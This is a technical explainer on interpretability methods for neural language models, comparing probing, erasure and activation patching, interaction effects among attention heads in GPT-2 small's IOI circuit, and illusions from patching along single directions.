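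Many papers delete only the single direction that the probe found. *Refit the Probe* explains why this is not enough, using a state that holds a binary property y twice, h = (y, y). If the probe uses the first copy, deleting that copy leaves (0, y). The old probe then fails, but a new one can read y perfectly from the second copy. The effect of this deletion on the model's accuracy doesn't show whether the model needs y. Accuracy collapses if the model uses the first copy, even though y is still there, and stays the same if it uses the second, even though the model may depend on y.

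In small models trained to track a running state, such as whether a string so far contains an odd number of ones, deleting one direction still let a new probe recover the original accuracy in every case. The deletion reduced the models' own accuracy by at most 4.9% on two of the tasks. Erasing directions repeatedly, as in amnesic probing, removed 78–98% of their above-chance accuracy in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while random deletions of the same size removed no more than 3.9%. The small effects of deleting a single direction were therefore misleading. The same doubt applies to *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), which studied Minerva-7B. A probe distinguished true from false premises with 77% accuracy, and deleting its direction changed only three outputs, as many as an unrelated control did.

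Even deleting several directions may leave the property in place. *Beyond Accuracy* (Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues, 2026) estimated the directions that distinguish eleven languages in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Deleting ten of these directions at selected layers reduced the original probe's accuracy to between 24% and 36% in three of the models, but newly trained probes stayed above 99.7% in all four.

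Erasure can also remove too much. Elazar and colleagues deleted 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional states to erase grammatical relations. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of their experiments, and in two of them random deletion did more damage than targeted erasure. For the 45 parts of speech, word accuracy was 14.6% after erasure and 4.9% after random deletion, so this result gives no evidence that BERT used part of speech.

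They then tried two methods meant to remove less from the state. For each label, mean projection deletes the direction from the average state of all other labels to the average state of that label. LEACE removes all linearly readable information about the property and is designed to distort the state as little as possible. With 45 directions removed, word accuracy fell to 65.4% under mean projection and 71.0% under LEACE, compared with about 94% after the random deletions. This again supports the view that BERT uses part of speech, but it also suggests that much of the original drop to 12.3% came from damage to other information in the state.

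### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies these levels to a model's refusal of harmful requests.

| Level | Question | What a positive result supports | What it does not support |
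|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the states at this layer predict whether the model refuses? | Refusal is decodable from this layer. | The layer computes refusal, or the model represents refusal there. |
| Intervention | Does replacing the state change how often the model refuses? | This edit changes refusal under the tested conditions. | This is the refusal mechanism, or the effect extends to new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusals). |
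| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where a jailbreak worked, what change would have made the model refuse? | This change would have caused refusal in this run. | The same change would work on other prompts. |

A probe shows that the state h is associated with y, whether the model refuses, meaning that p(y | h) differs from p(y). A patch concerns p(y | do(h := h̃)), where "do" means that the experimenter set the state to h̃ instead of observing it. If an earlier layer affects both h and, by a different route, the refusal, a probe at h can predict refusal well even though changing h has no effect.

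The line between intervention and counterfactual is less clear in a neural network than in medicine, where nobody can give the same patient both treatments at the same moment. With fixed weights and no random sampling, an experimenter can rerun the same prompt with a proposed edit and see whether the model refuses. This shows what that edit does on that prompt, but not what untested edits would do. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) calls its edits interventions because they replace one state with another, although earlier papers call similar edits counterfactuals.

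### When probes and patches disagree

A probe and a patch at the same place can give four combinations of results, and all four occur in a study by Huang and Chang (2025), *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*. They trained an image transformer to count black shapes on a grid. It has one position for each square of the image and a summary position from which it computes its answer. They patched between images with different numbers of shapes and trained linear probes to read the total count.

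| | Patch changes the answer | Patch does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Probe reads the count well** | Summary position, final layers | Summary position, middle layers; shape positions, final layers |
| **Probe reads it poorly** | Shape positions, early and middle layers | Summary position, early layers |

#### Decodable, with a patch effect

The patch copies the decoded property along with everything else that differs between the two states. A successful patch therefore suggests that the model uses the property, but the effect may come from another difference. At the summary position, patching in the final layers is also almost guaranteed to succeed.

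Even when a probe's direction affects a model's output, the features most aligned with it may not be the ones that affect the output most. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) decomposed the direction of a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B into sparse autoencoder features. Of the 200 features most aligned with the probe, only 22 were also among the 200 that the model's choice between "True" and "False" was most sensitive to. Removing up to 54 of the shared features flipped as many as 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features ranked highly only by the probe and 1% for random features.

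Some of this difference is to be expected, since the shared features were chosen partly for their influence on the output. The difference was also smaller on statements held out from the ranking, where the shared features flipped 12.2% of answers and the probe-only features flipped 8.5%. Still, the probe's weights alone poorly predicted which features would change the answer.

#### Decodable, without a patch effect

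The property may be a by-product that no later layer uses, or the model may have already used it, which could explain why patching the shapes stops working in the final layers. Later layers may also overwrite the patched state. Huang and Chang suggest that this happens at the summary position in the middle layers, where attention may still be bringing in information from elsewhere. In Laya, too, probes could read the option names from the markers long before patching the markers had much effect.

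Patching can also give a null result when the model uses the property but has more than one copy of it, a case of what Mueller (2024, *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*) calls overdetermination. Information can also spread beyond the patched location. In image classifiers, Wang and Lu (2026, *Inference Dynamics*) replaced the states at the location of a visual cue, such as the background behind a bird, with states from a matching image without the cue. This could undo the cue's effect when done in earlier layers, but not in later ones, where the effect no longer depended on the original location. Patching also cannot reveal the use of a property that is the same in both prompts.

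#### Not linearly decodable, but with a patch effect

A probe may fail because the state encodes the property in a way that a linear probe cannot read, because the probe had too few examples, or because the experimenter probed for the wrong property. For example, in the early layers of the counting model, the state at a shape's position need only encode that a shape is there. Copying this state into an image with one shape makes the model answer "two", even though no single position yet holds the total.

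In the middle layers, patching the position of a shape present in both images also changed the count, so that position held some information about the rest of the image. But the information was imprecise. When the clean image had four shapes and the corrupted image had one, patching that shape's position raised the answer to two, and patching further shapes never brought it to four.

#### Neither

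The most likely explanation is that the information has not reached this position, as with the summary position in the early layers. Elazar and colleagues go further and argue that if a probe does no better than chance, the model cannot be using the information. This claim is too strong for a linear probe, because the model may use a nonlinear encoding, and the patch could miss the effect of that encoding if there is a second copy of the information elsewhere.

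### Completeness and selectivity of an edit

To find out whether the property itself is responsible for an effect, an experimenter has to change only that property. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured how well existing methods do this in BERT. They used sentences of the form "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", where the verb should agree with "boy". The edit was supposed to change the grammatical number of the subject but not that of "keys".

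They scored each edit with separate probes that had no part in making it. Completeness is 1 minus the distance between the probe's output for the subject's number and the intended output, so an edit that fully turns singular into plural scores 1. (This is a property of an edit and has nothing to do with the completeness of a circuit.) Selectivity is 1 minus the scaled change in the probe's output for the other noun, a different use of the word from Hewitt and Liang's. Reliability combines the two:

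reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

These are the scores in BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting:

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Erases number by repeated linear probing, as in amnesic probing | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| AlterRep | Uses the same kind of linear probes to switch the number | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
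| FGSM | Switches the number by following the gradient of a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

Stronger edits generally changed the target more fully but did more damage to the other property. No method was reliable in every layer. The nonlinear methods did better than AlterRep in layers 1 to 9 and worse in layers 10 to 12, which fits the idea that BERT encodes number less linearly in its earlier layers.

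Switching the property was more reliable than erasing it. Canby and colleagues think this is because no English sentence corresponds to an erased state. For example, "boy" can become "boys", but it cannot lose its number altogether. The scoring probes' training data included no such states, so the measurement method may partly explain the low completeness of erasure.

Khorasani and colleagues used the same scores on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their method moves the last layer's state in the direction that most favours the other verb form, and needs no probe to make this edit. On sentences from Wikipedia, it reached a completeness of 0.94 and a selectivity of 0.81, compared with 0.95 and 0.65 for AlterRep. The method therefore controls the output precisely, but a change of verb after such an edit is not evidence that the model uses the subject's number, because the method selects the edit for its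 effect on the verb.

### Connecting the property to the effect

An edit aimed at one property can improve the output for an unrelated reason. When Punglia and colleagues weakened the language directions in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B and strengthened them in the upper ones, its accuracy on maths problems in eleven languages rose from 62.8% to 65.8%. But the share of answers in the language of the question fell from 99.8% to 80.6%, and the share that were both correct and in that language fell from 62.6% to 53.8%. Putting the worked examples and answer cue in English or Chinese, without editing the states, often gave similar gains in accuracy, again with far fewer answers in the original language. The edit may therefore have raised accuracy by changing the language of some answers, so the gain does not show that information about language had been interfering with the reasoning.

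Suppose a probe can predict from the last token's state in GPT-2 small which name occurs twice, and patching this state restores the logit difference. These results show that the information is present at the last token and that changing the state there changes the output. They don't show whether the model uses the name itself or its position in the opening clause.

To separate the effects of name and position, one could edit the state so that it encodes the other name but the same position, and use independent probes to check that only the name has changed. If the logit difference then changes with the name, and a random edit of the same size has no such effect, that is good evidence that the name matters. However, the edit could still act through a pathway the model does not normally use.

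## Does a measured effect hold when other parts of the model change?

Circuit explanations often combine patch effects as if each would stay the same when other components change. A single patch does not test this assumption, which can be badly wrong. In GPT-2 small, one Name Mover head has an effect of 2.58 on the logit difference under denoising but only 0.29 under noising.

### Pure effects and interactions

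*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) explains this gap with four runs. Let a be the clean prompt, a′ the corrupted prompt, M the component and Y the output measure.

| Output | Prompt | Output of M comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Y(a) | Clean | Clean run |
| Y(a′, M(a)) | Corrupted | Clean run |
| Y(a, M(a′)) | Clean | Corrupted run |
| Y(a′) | Corrupted | Corrupted run |

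Denoising measures what they call the pure indirect effect (PIE):

PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

Noising measures how much the output falls when M takes its corrupted value:

noising effect = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

Subtracting the PIE from the noising effect leaves the interaction (INT):

INT = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′)

The noising effect equals PIE + INT. The interaction (INT) is the change in M's effect when the rest of the model goes from its corrupted state to its clean one. If it is positive, M has a larger effect in the clean run.

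The PIE is M's effect when everything else is in its corrupted state, while noising gives M's effect when everything else is in its clean state. The word "pure" can mislead by suggesting that the PIE is the effect M would have in isolation. Papers also use these names differently. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the noising effect the natural indirect effect, but Pearl originally gave that name to the quantity they call the PIE.

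The interaction also affects how one divides up the total gap between the two prompts. Holding M at its corrupted value and changing everything else gives the pure direct effect, PDE = Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′). The total is then

Y(a) − Y(a′) = PIE + PDE + INT

The interaction depends on both M and the rest of the model, so it can't be attributed to either alone. If a paper reports M's effect as a share of the total, that share includes the interaction with noising but not with denoising.

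#### AND, OR and addition

The simplest cases are Heimersheim and Nanda's two examples, in which the output requires both components (an AND gate) or at least one of them (an OR gate). Components A and B are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the experimenter patches A. The last row shows the result when the contributions of A and B add.

| Output | Y(a) | Y(a′, M(a)) | Y(a, M(a′)) | Y(a′) | Denoising | Noising | INT |
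|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A AND B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A OR B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| A + B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The interaction is positive for AND and negative for OR. Only when the contributions add do denoising and noising agree.

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) use this pattern to classify the connections in a circuit. They search for a circuit once by noising and once by denoising. A connection that only noising finds belongs to an AND gate, one that only denoising finds belongs to an OR gate, and one that both find belongs to what they call an ADDER gate.

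The classification into AND, OR and ADDER gates was tested on the IOI task in GPT-2 small by removing one or two connections into the same component. For AND gates, removing one connection did about as much damage as removing two. For OR gates, removing one had little effect, and for ADDER gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one. In the circuits examined, OR gates almost always joined heads with the same role, while AND gates typically joined heads with different roles.

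The labels depend partly on how many connections each search keeps. If the noising search keeps many more than the denoising search, some ADDER connections will look like AND connections, so Chen and colleagues kept the same number from each. The gates are also only rough descriptions of heads whose effects vary by degree, and no gate obviously describes a head that works against the right answer.

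### Why interaction is possible at every component

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so there is always a route around any component, called the skip connection. Where an attention head writes, the residual stream is r + h, where h is the head's output and r is everything that bypasses the head: the stream that entered the layer and the outputs of the layer's other heads. Patching the head changes h but not r.

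The later layers receive only the sum r + h, so the output measure can be written as Y = Ψ(r + h), where Ψ represents the computation from that sum to the output measure. The effect of changing h can depend on r because the later layers rescale the stream, compute attention weights from it and pass it through MLP blocks. If Ψ were a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, a given change in h would have the same effect for every r.

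If Ψ(z) = z², and r and h are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, the four outputs are 4, 1, 1 and 0. The denoising effect is then 1, the noising effect is 3 and the interaction is 2. The head writes the same thing in both experiments, so the difference between the two effects comes from the curvature of Ψ.

For smooth functions in general, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

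INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

Here δ_M is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, δ_B is the change in what bypasses it, and H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the states between the four runs. The interaction is therefore zero if either the component's output or the bypass does not change, or if the effects of the two changes add. Otherwise, its size is at most the product of the sizes of the two changes and the largest curvature between them.

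This explains why some studies find almost no interaction, because both changes are small when the clean and corrupted prompts are very similar. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads in GPT-2 small by average noising effect and by average PIE. On subject-verb agreement, where the corrupted prompt changes one word between singular and plural, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.996. On the IOI task, the correlation was 0.919 when they swapped the names, but only 0.509 when they replaced them with three unrelated names. With unrelated names in GPT-2 medium, it was 0.15.

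However, choosing similar prompts to avoid interaction can hide the role of some heads. The noising ranking placed all four Induction heads in the IOI circuit outside the top 26 when the names were swapped, but placed one of them second when the names were unrelated. The swapped prompt still contains a repeated name, so it can't show much about the heads that detect repetition.

Interaction is also rare in many of the artificial models that researchers use to test circuit-finding methods. Tracr compiles human-written programs into transformer weights and stores each variable in a separate part of the residual stream. In 99 of 129 Tracr programs, the interaction was below 0.00001 for every component and pair of inputs. A method that assumes independent effects could do well on these models and still fail on GPT-2.

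### Interactions in the IOI heads

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 IOI prompt pairs. The corrupted prompts used the same templates as the clean ones with three unrelated names, and each patch covered all token positions. These are the average results for seven heads, in logits. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, counting both from zero.

| Head | Role | Denoising (PIE) | INT | Noising |
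|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name Mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| L9H6 | Name Mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| L10H10 | Backup Name Mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 |
| L8H6 | S-Inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| L3H0 | Duplicate Token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 |
| L10H7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |

L9H9 has the largest PIE of any head. Its clean output raises the logit of the right name even when patched into a run whose prompt does not contain that name. But corrupting L9H9 in the clean run has a noising effect of only 0.294, because the rest of the model compensates for most of the loss. L9H6, another Name Mover, has a negative noising effect, so corrupting it slightly improves the answer. It ranks second of the 144 heads by denoising but 142nd by noising.

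The Induction and Duplicate Token heads show the opposite pattern. They help detect the repeated name, but this signal has almost no effect unless the rest of the model is in a state that can use it. Denoising one of these heads alone in a prompt with no repeated name therefore has almost no effect. All nine of the circuit's Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token heads rank in the top 26 under noising, but only one of them, L5H5, does under denoising.

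Neither ranking is the correct one, because noising understates the effects of heads that the model can compensate for, and denoising understates the effects of heads that need others to be active. The effects also vary a lot across prompt pairs. For 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit, the standard deviation of the PIE was larger than the absolute value of its mean, so a head's average effect may be a poor guide to its effect on any one prompt.

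### Interactions between sets of heads

An explanation of a whole circuit has to predict what happens when several heads change together. For two heads, or two groups of heads, the cross-interaction is the part of their joint effect that their separate effects leave out:

xINT(A, B) = effect of ablating both − effect of ablating A − effect of ablating B

The cross-interaction is also the amount by which A's effect changes when B is ablated. Its sign is opposite to that of INT because INT compares a clean context with a corrupted one, while the cross-interaction compares a context with B ablated to one with B intact. With an AND gate, ablating A, B or both lowers the output by 1, so the cross-interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. With an OR gate, ablating either one alone changes nothing and ablating both lowers the output by 1, so it is +1.

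For larger sets, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the joint effect is the sum of the single effects plus one cross-interaction term for every subset of two or more components. Three heads have four such terms, one for each pair and one for the triple. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit have about 67 million. Many of these terms may be tiny, but measuring heads one at a time does not show which.

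#### Ablating everything costs less than ablating the circuit

Interactions between groups can be large on the same 1,000 prompt pairs. Ablating a head here means replacing its output with its output on the corrupted prompt.

| Heads ablated | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 heads in the circuit | 4.75 |
| The 118 heads outside it | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

If the effects of ablating the circuit and the other heads were additive, ablating all the heads would cause a drop of 6.19 logits. The actual drop was 3.68, smaller than the drop from ablating the circuit alone. This was also true of 860 of the 1,000 individual pairs. The cross-interaction between the circuit and the other heads was −2.52.

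Ablating the other 118 heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is already ablated, because those heads then push the model towards the wrong name. Dividing the circuit's effect (4.75) by the effect of all the heads (3.68) gives 129%, which makes no sense as a share.

#### Reading the sign of a cross-interaction

All 36 pairs of an S-Inhibition head with a Duplicate Token, Induction or Previous Token head had negative cross-interactions. This fits the proposed mechanism, in which the S-Inhibition heads use information from these earlier heads. If an earlier head stops supplying that information, ablating the S-Inhibition head removes less.

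A positive cross-interaction does not always mean that two components do the same job. The S-Inhibition heads also had positive cross-interactions with both Negative Name Movers, which lower the score of the right answer. Ablating the S-Inhibition head L8H6 halved the effect of L10H7, a Negative Name Mover, from −1.25 to −0.62. The change is positive because L10H7 lowered the score less, not because one head replaced the other.

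The greater-than task shows a clearer case of overlap. In this task, GPT-2 small completes prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a year later than 32. Ablating one early MLP block, MLP1, lowered the score gap between valid and invalid years by 0.374, and ablating the next block, MLP2, lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. A chain alone would make the combined drop smaller than the sum, yet the circuit's original description treated the early MLP blocks largely as a chain.

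#### Heads that compensate for others

Compensation also occurs beyond the Backup Name Movers, its best-known example. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that ablating one attention layer of a language model caused another layer to compensate, even in models trained without dropout. (Dropout randomly disables parts of a network during training, which would encourage backups to develop.) According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the compensation in that study made up for about 70% of the lost contribution, so the remaining 30% would usually still be visible.

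*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports similar but imperfect compensation for many heads in the later layers of several models. The Pythia-1B result comes from ablating each head over a million tokens of ordinary text, so it does not depend on a task like IOI.

Heads can compensate for a lost component without being spare copies of it. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examined how later heads respond when the three Name Movers in GPT-2 small are removed. The two Negative Name Movers accounted for 39% of the compensation. They can raise the logit difference by opposing the correct name less than before.

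Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, use compensation to search for backup heads. They ablate a chosen set of heads, then measure the effect of ablating each remaining head and compare it with that head's effect in the intact model. The heads whose effects grow most are the likely backups. For each head, the change in its effect on the logits is exactly the sum of its interactions with every non-empty subset of the ablated heads. With three ablated heads, that sum has seven terms, but they can find the total without measuring each term separately.

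In GPT-2 small, ablating the three Name Movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight known Backup Name Movers rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the Name Movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as would be expected from their individual effects.

The method distinguished the known backups from other heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best score that used only the intact model. As a control, Gong and colleagues ablated other sets of three heads at similar depths, chosen so that removing them did similar damage. The AUROC fell to about 0.40, so the method was responding to the particular heads removed and not just to damage. The method requires the researcher to choose which set of heads to remove.

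The known backups respond unequally when the Name Movers are ablated. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the four backups that most resemble Name Movers had nearly the same noising effect with or without the ablation. L11H2 changed the most, going from lowering the logit difference by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24. This accounts for more than half of the total change across the eight backups, which is about 1.06 logits. Gong and colleagues found that the group's direct contribution rose by 1.11, so the two studies broadly agree on the size of the response, although they used different measures.

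### The states that patching can reach

Patching one site at a time can easily miss interactions because it produces only some of the combinations of internal states. Kadu and colleagues analyse this problem for a head A whose output feeds a later head B. If u and v are the changes in A's and B's outputs from their clean values, each simplified to a single number, then the clean run is (u, v) = (0, 0).

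Let u and v be the changes in the outputs of two heads, A and B, where A runs before B. When the experimenter patches A, B recomputes its output. Suppose that v = mu in this case, where m is a constant. When the experimenter patches B, A has already run, so u stays at 0. By patching one head at a time, the experimenter can therefore test only combinations of u and v on the lines v = mu and u = 0, however many values they try.

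Now take any proposed mechanism and add the term u(v − mu) to its prediction. This term is zero on both lines, so the new mechanism fits every one-site result exactly as well as the original did. For example, let m = 1 and compare these two mechanisms:

- Mechanism 1: Y = u + v
- Mechanism 2: Y = u + v + u(v − u)

| Experiment | u | v | Mechanism 1 | Mechanism 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
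| Patch A and let B recompute | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Patch B | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Patch A and hold B at its clean output | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Patch A and B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The first three experiments can't distinguish the mechanisms. Under both, changing B's output from 0 to 2 adds 2 when A is clean. Once A has changed, the same change to B still adds 2 under Mechanism 1 but adds 4 under Mechanism 2.

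#### How many cubic hypotheses remain

Kadu and colleagues count how much one-site patching leaves open when the possible mechanisms are cubic polynomials, meaning sums of terms such as u, uv and u²v with no more than three factors. With two sites, a cubic has ten coefficients:

1, u, v, u², uv, v², u³, u²v, uv², v³

Along a straight line, any cubic becomes a cubic in one variable, which has four coefficients. Two lines therefore give eight constraints, but only seven are independent because the lines cross at the clean state, where both give the same value. This leaves three of the ten dimensions (30.0%) undetermined, spanned by u(v − mu), u²(v − mu) and uv(v − mu).

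With k sites, the k lines through the clean state give 4k − (k − 1) = 3k + 1 independent constraints on (k + 1)(k + 2)(k + 3)/6 coefficients.

| Sites | Coefficients | Constraints | Undetermined | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 3 | 30.0% |
| 3 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 50.0% |
| 4 | 35 | 13 | 22 | 62.9% |
| 5 | 56 | 16 | 40 | 71.4% |

These percentages are shares of the dimensions of a set of hypotheses. They don't mean that 30% of two-site explanations are wrong, or that real networks use the missing terms. The result shows that more one-site patches of the same kind cannot settle the question. Patching all the sites together can settle it if the patches cover every combination of four different values per site, but five sites would require 1,024 states.

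#### Connections in real models

The exact percentages apply only to affine connections, where B's output changes linearly with A. Among other idealised connections, if the connection rescales its input as a transformer's normalisation steps do, the only terms that one-site patching can miss completely are those with at least five factors. If the connection is a simple softmax, one-site patching can't completely miss any polynomial term.

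In trained models, the recorded states only roughly follow a line or curve. Kadu and colleagues analysed 185 runs on pairs of attention layers in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. One-site patching could always provide some evidence about a cubic hypothesis, but its evidence about the interaction was often weak. In 171 runs, the term predicted from the connection was more than ten times as large, in mean square, when both sites were patched as when only one was. This comparison shows how visible the term would be if the model used it, but not whether the model does use it. The researchers had also already inspected the data before this re-analysis.

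One-site and joint patching should be compared over the same range of patch values. In an early version, the one-site patches went beyond the clean and donor values by half the distance between them, while the joint patches stayed within those values. Joint patching then seemed to give weaker evidence than one-site patching about at least one hypothesis in 105 of the 185 runs. Matching the ranges reduced this to nine runs.

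### The four-point contrast

A direct test needs no polynomial. Let u and v now stand for complete replacement outputs of A and B, with 0 for the clean output of either. Kadu and colleagues compare B's effect after A has changed with B's effect while A is clean:

T(u, v) = [Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0)] − [Y(0, v) − Y(0, 0)]

If T is zero, B's measured effect is the same in that state of A. The second bracket can be calculated from the clean run and an ordinary patch of B. The first bracket needs two more runs, one with both outputs replaced and one with A's output replaced while B is held at its clean output. In the example above, T = 0 for Mechanism 1 and T = 2 for Mechanism 2.

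They applied the test to 12 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, each made up of one of four S-Inhibition heads and one of three Name Movers, on three prompts. Of the 36 runs, 31 gave enough variation in the output to analyse. In the median run, the Name Mover's effect changed by 2.62% of its typical size, or about 0.007 logits. Each run's figure is a root mean square over 256 combinations of replacement outputs, so positive and negative changes do not cancel.

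Individual states could deviate more. The largest change within a run was typically 17.4% of the Name Mover's effect, and the largest in any run was about 0.30 logits. Reusing the effect is therefore reasonable for a rough average on these prompts, but less safe for a claim about a single state.

The researchers then preregistered a replication with 24 new prompts from eight templates. In all eight templates, the average change was below 0.10 logits and below 1% of the full range of the Name Mover's effect. The 1% threshold is less strict than it may seem, because the full range included patches beyond the clean and donor values and, in the first experiment, was typically 6.47 times the typical effect.

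The replication did not settle whether the S-Inhibition heads interact with the Name Movers more than unrelated heads do. As controls, the researchers used four heads from early layers with no known role in the task. Only 111 of 268 control runs gave a contrast more than ten times the numerical error of the computation, which was too few to compare the groups under the registered rule. The researchers therefore still describe the overall result as exploratory, although the finding that the changes are small did replicate.

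Fitting a curve to the one-site data could not replace the two extra runs. A cubic model fitted to these data predicted the contrasts with a typical error of 7.45 logits, while predicting zero gave an error of 0.010. The one-site data contained too little information about the interaction for the fitted terms to predict the contrasts usefully.

### Why the two results are compatible

L9H9 is one of the Name Movers in both studies. Its interaction is −2.281 in one study, but in the other a typical run changed a Name Mover's effect by less than 3%. Both studies combine four outputs in the same way and hold the Name Mover's output at a chosen value, but they differ in what else they change.

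Vaidyanathan and colleagues change everything that bypasses L9H9 by switching the whole residual stream between a prompt with a repeated name and one with three unrelated names. Kadu and colleagues keep the clean prompt and change the output of one S-Inhibition head, so much less of the stream changes. The formula for INT covers both cases if δ_B is whatever change reaches the stream around the Name Mover. A small change in one direction can easily produce a small interaction even when changing the whole prompt produces a large one.

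According to Wang and colleagues, the S-Inhibition heads mainly influence the Name Mover by steering its attention, which changes its output. Holding that output fixed also excludes this influence. The four-point contrast replaces the Name Mover's output, so it tests only whether the later layers add the two heads' outputs together.

In a chain where B copies A and the output copies B, ablating A, B or both lowers the output by 1. The joint drop is 1 less than the sum of the separate drops, so the cross-interaction is −1. But if the experimenter fixes B's output, its effect stays the same when A changes, so the four-point contrast is 0 even though B depends completely on A. The small contrast in GPT-2 is therefore consistent with the IOI circuit, but does not confirm the circuit's link between the S-Inhibition heads and the Name Movers' attention.

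| Quantity | What changes around the head | Can the head recompute its output? |
|---|---|---|
| INT | Everything that bypasses it | No |
| Cross-interaction | Another head or group of heads | Yes, when only an earlier head is ablated |
| Four-point contrast | One earlier head | No |

### A test for reusing an effect

Before a larger explanation reuses B's effect in a situation where A has changed, the effect should pass this test:

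1. Choose the prompts, the changes to A and B, and the largest acceptable error before looking at the results.
2. Run all four combinations of clean and replaced outputs. B's effect with A changed should match its effect with A clean, within the chosen error, in every state the explanation covers and not only on average.
3. Patch A alone, let B recompute, and record B's new output. If it has changed, the explanation must include A's influence on B and use B's new output to predict the result.
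4. Repeat the comparison on new prompts.

In the IOI experiment, the median run's average change would fall within a 5% error limit, but the largest change in a typical run would exceed it. A researcher who wants to predict individual outputs needs the stricter comparison, which uses the largest change.

For a group of heads, the researcher should also change the whole group together and compare the result with the prediction, because testing every pair can miss an effect. Suppose a model has three copies of the same signal and needs only one. Ablating any one or two copies does nothing, so every individual effect and every pairwise interaction is zero, but ablating all three destroys the behaviour. This is one reason a circuit needs separate tests of completeness.

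Passing the test supports reuse only for the tested states and prompts. Some forced combinations of outputs may also lie outside the range the model normally produces, and an effect that holds for those combinations may be weak evidence about the model's ordinary computation.

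## Can a patch work through a route the model does not normally use?

A patch can produce the expected answer through a part of the network that is inactive in both the clean and the corrupted run. The result looks as if the experimenter had found the mechanism the model normally uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) call this an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* They found it in patches that copy only part of a state, such as its value along a single direction.

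### Patching along one direction

To patch along a direction, the experimenter gives the receiving state the donor's value along that direction and leaves everything perpendicular to it unchanged. If v is a direction of length 1, h_A is the donor's state and h_B is the receiving state, then

h_patched = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B) v

Suppose a state has two coordinates. The first tracks a property and is 1 for one prompt and −1 for the other, but no later part of the model uses it. The output equals the second coordinate, which is always 0. The experimenter patches from (1, 0) into (−1, 0) along v = (1, 1)/√2. The states' components along v are 1/√2 and −1/√2, so the patch adds √2 × v, or (1, 1), to the receiving state.

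| What the experimenter copies | Patched state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| First coordinate | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second coordinate | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Whole state | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Value along (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 |

The patch changes the output through a coordinate that was 0 in both runs. Patching the other way gives (0, −1), so the patched output follows the property perfectly, although the unpatched output does not depend on it.

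Makelov and colleagues call the first coordinate's direction causally disconnected and the second's dormant. A patch along v = (cos α, sin α) changes the second coordinate by 2 cos α sin α, so its effect is largest at 45 degrees, where v mixes the two directions equally.

A false direction can give the same result as the true one even in a network that uses the property. Their toy network turns an input x into the state (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second coordinate plus the third, which is x. Patching the third coordinate from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 instead gives (3, 2, 1) and also an output of 5.

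### The illusion in the IOI task

Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a direction so that patching along it produces a desired output. This objective rewards any route that produces that output, whether or not the model normally uses it.

Many directions in an MLP block's hidden activations have no effect on the block's output. In GPT-2 small, each block expands the 768 numbers of the residual stream into 3,072 hidden activations, and a matrix called W_out then converts these back into 768 numbers. There are therefore at least 2,304 independent directions in which the hidden activations can change without changing the output.

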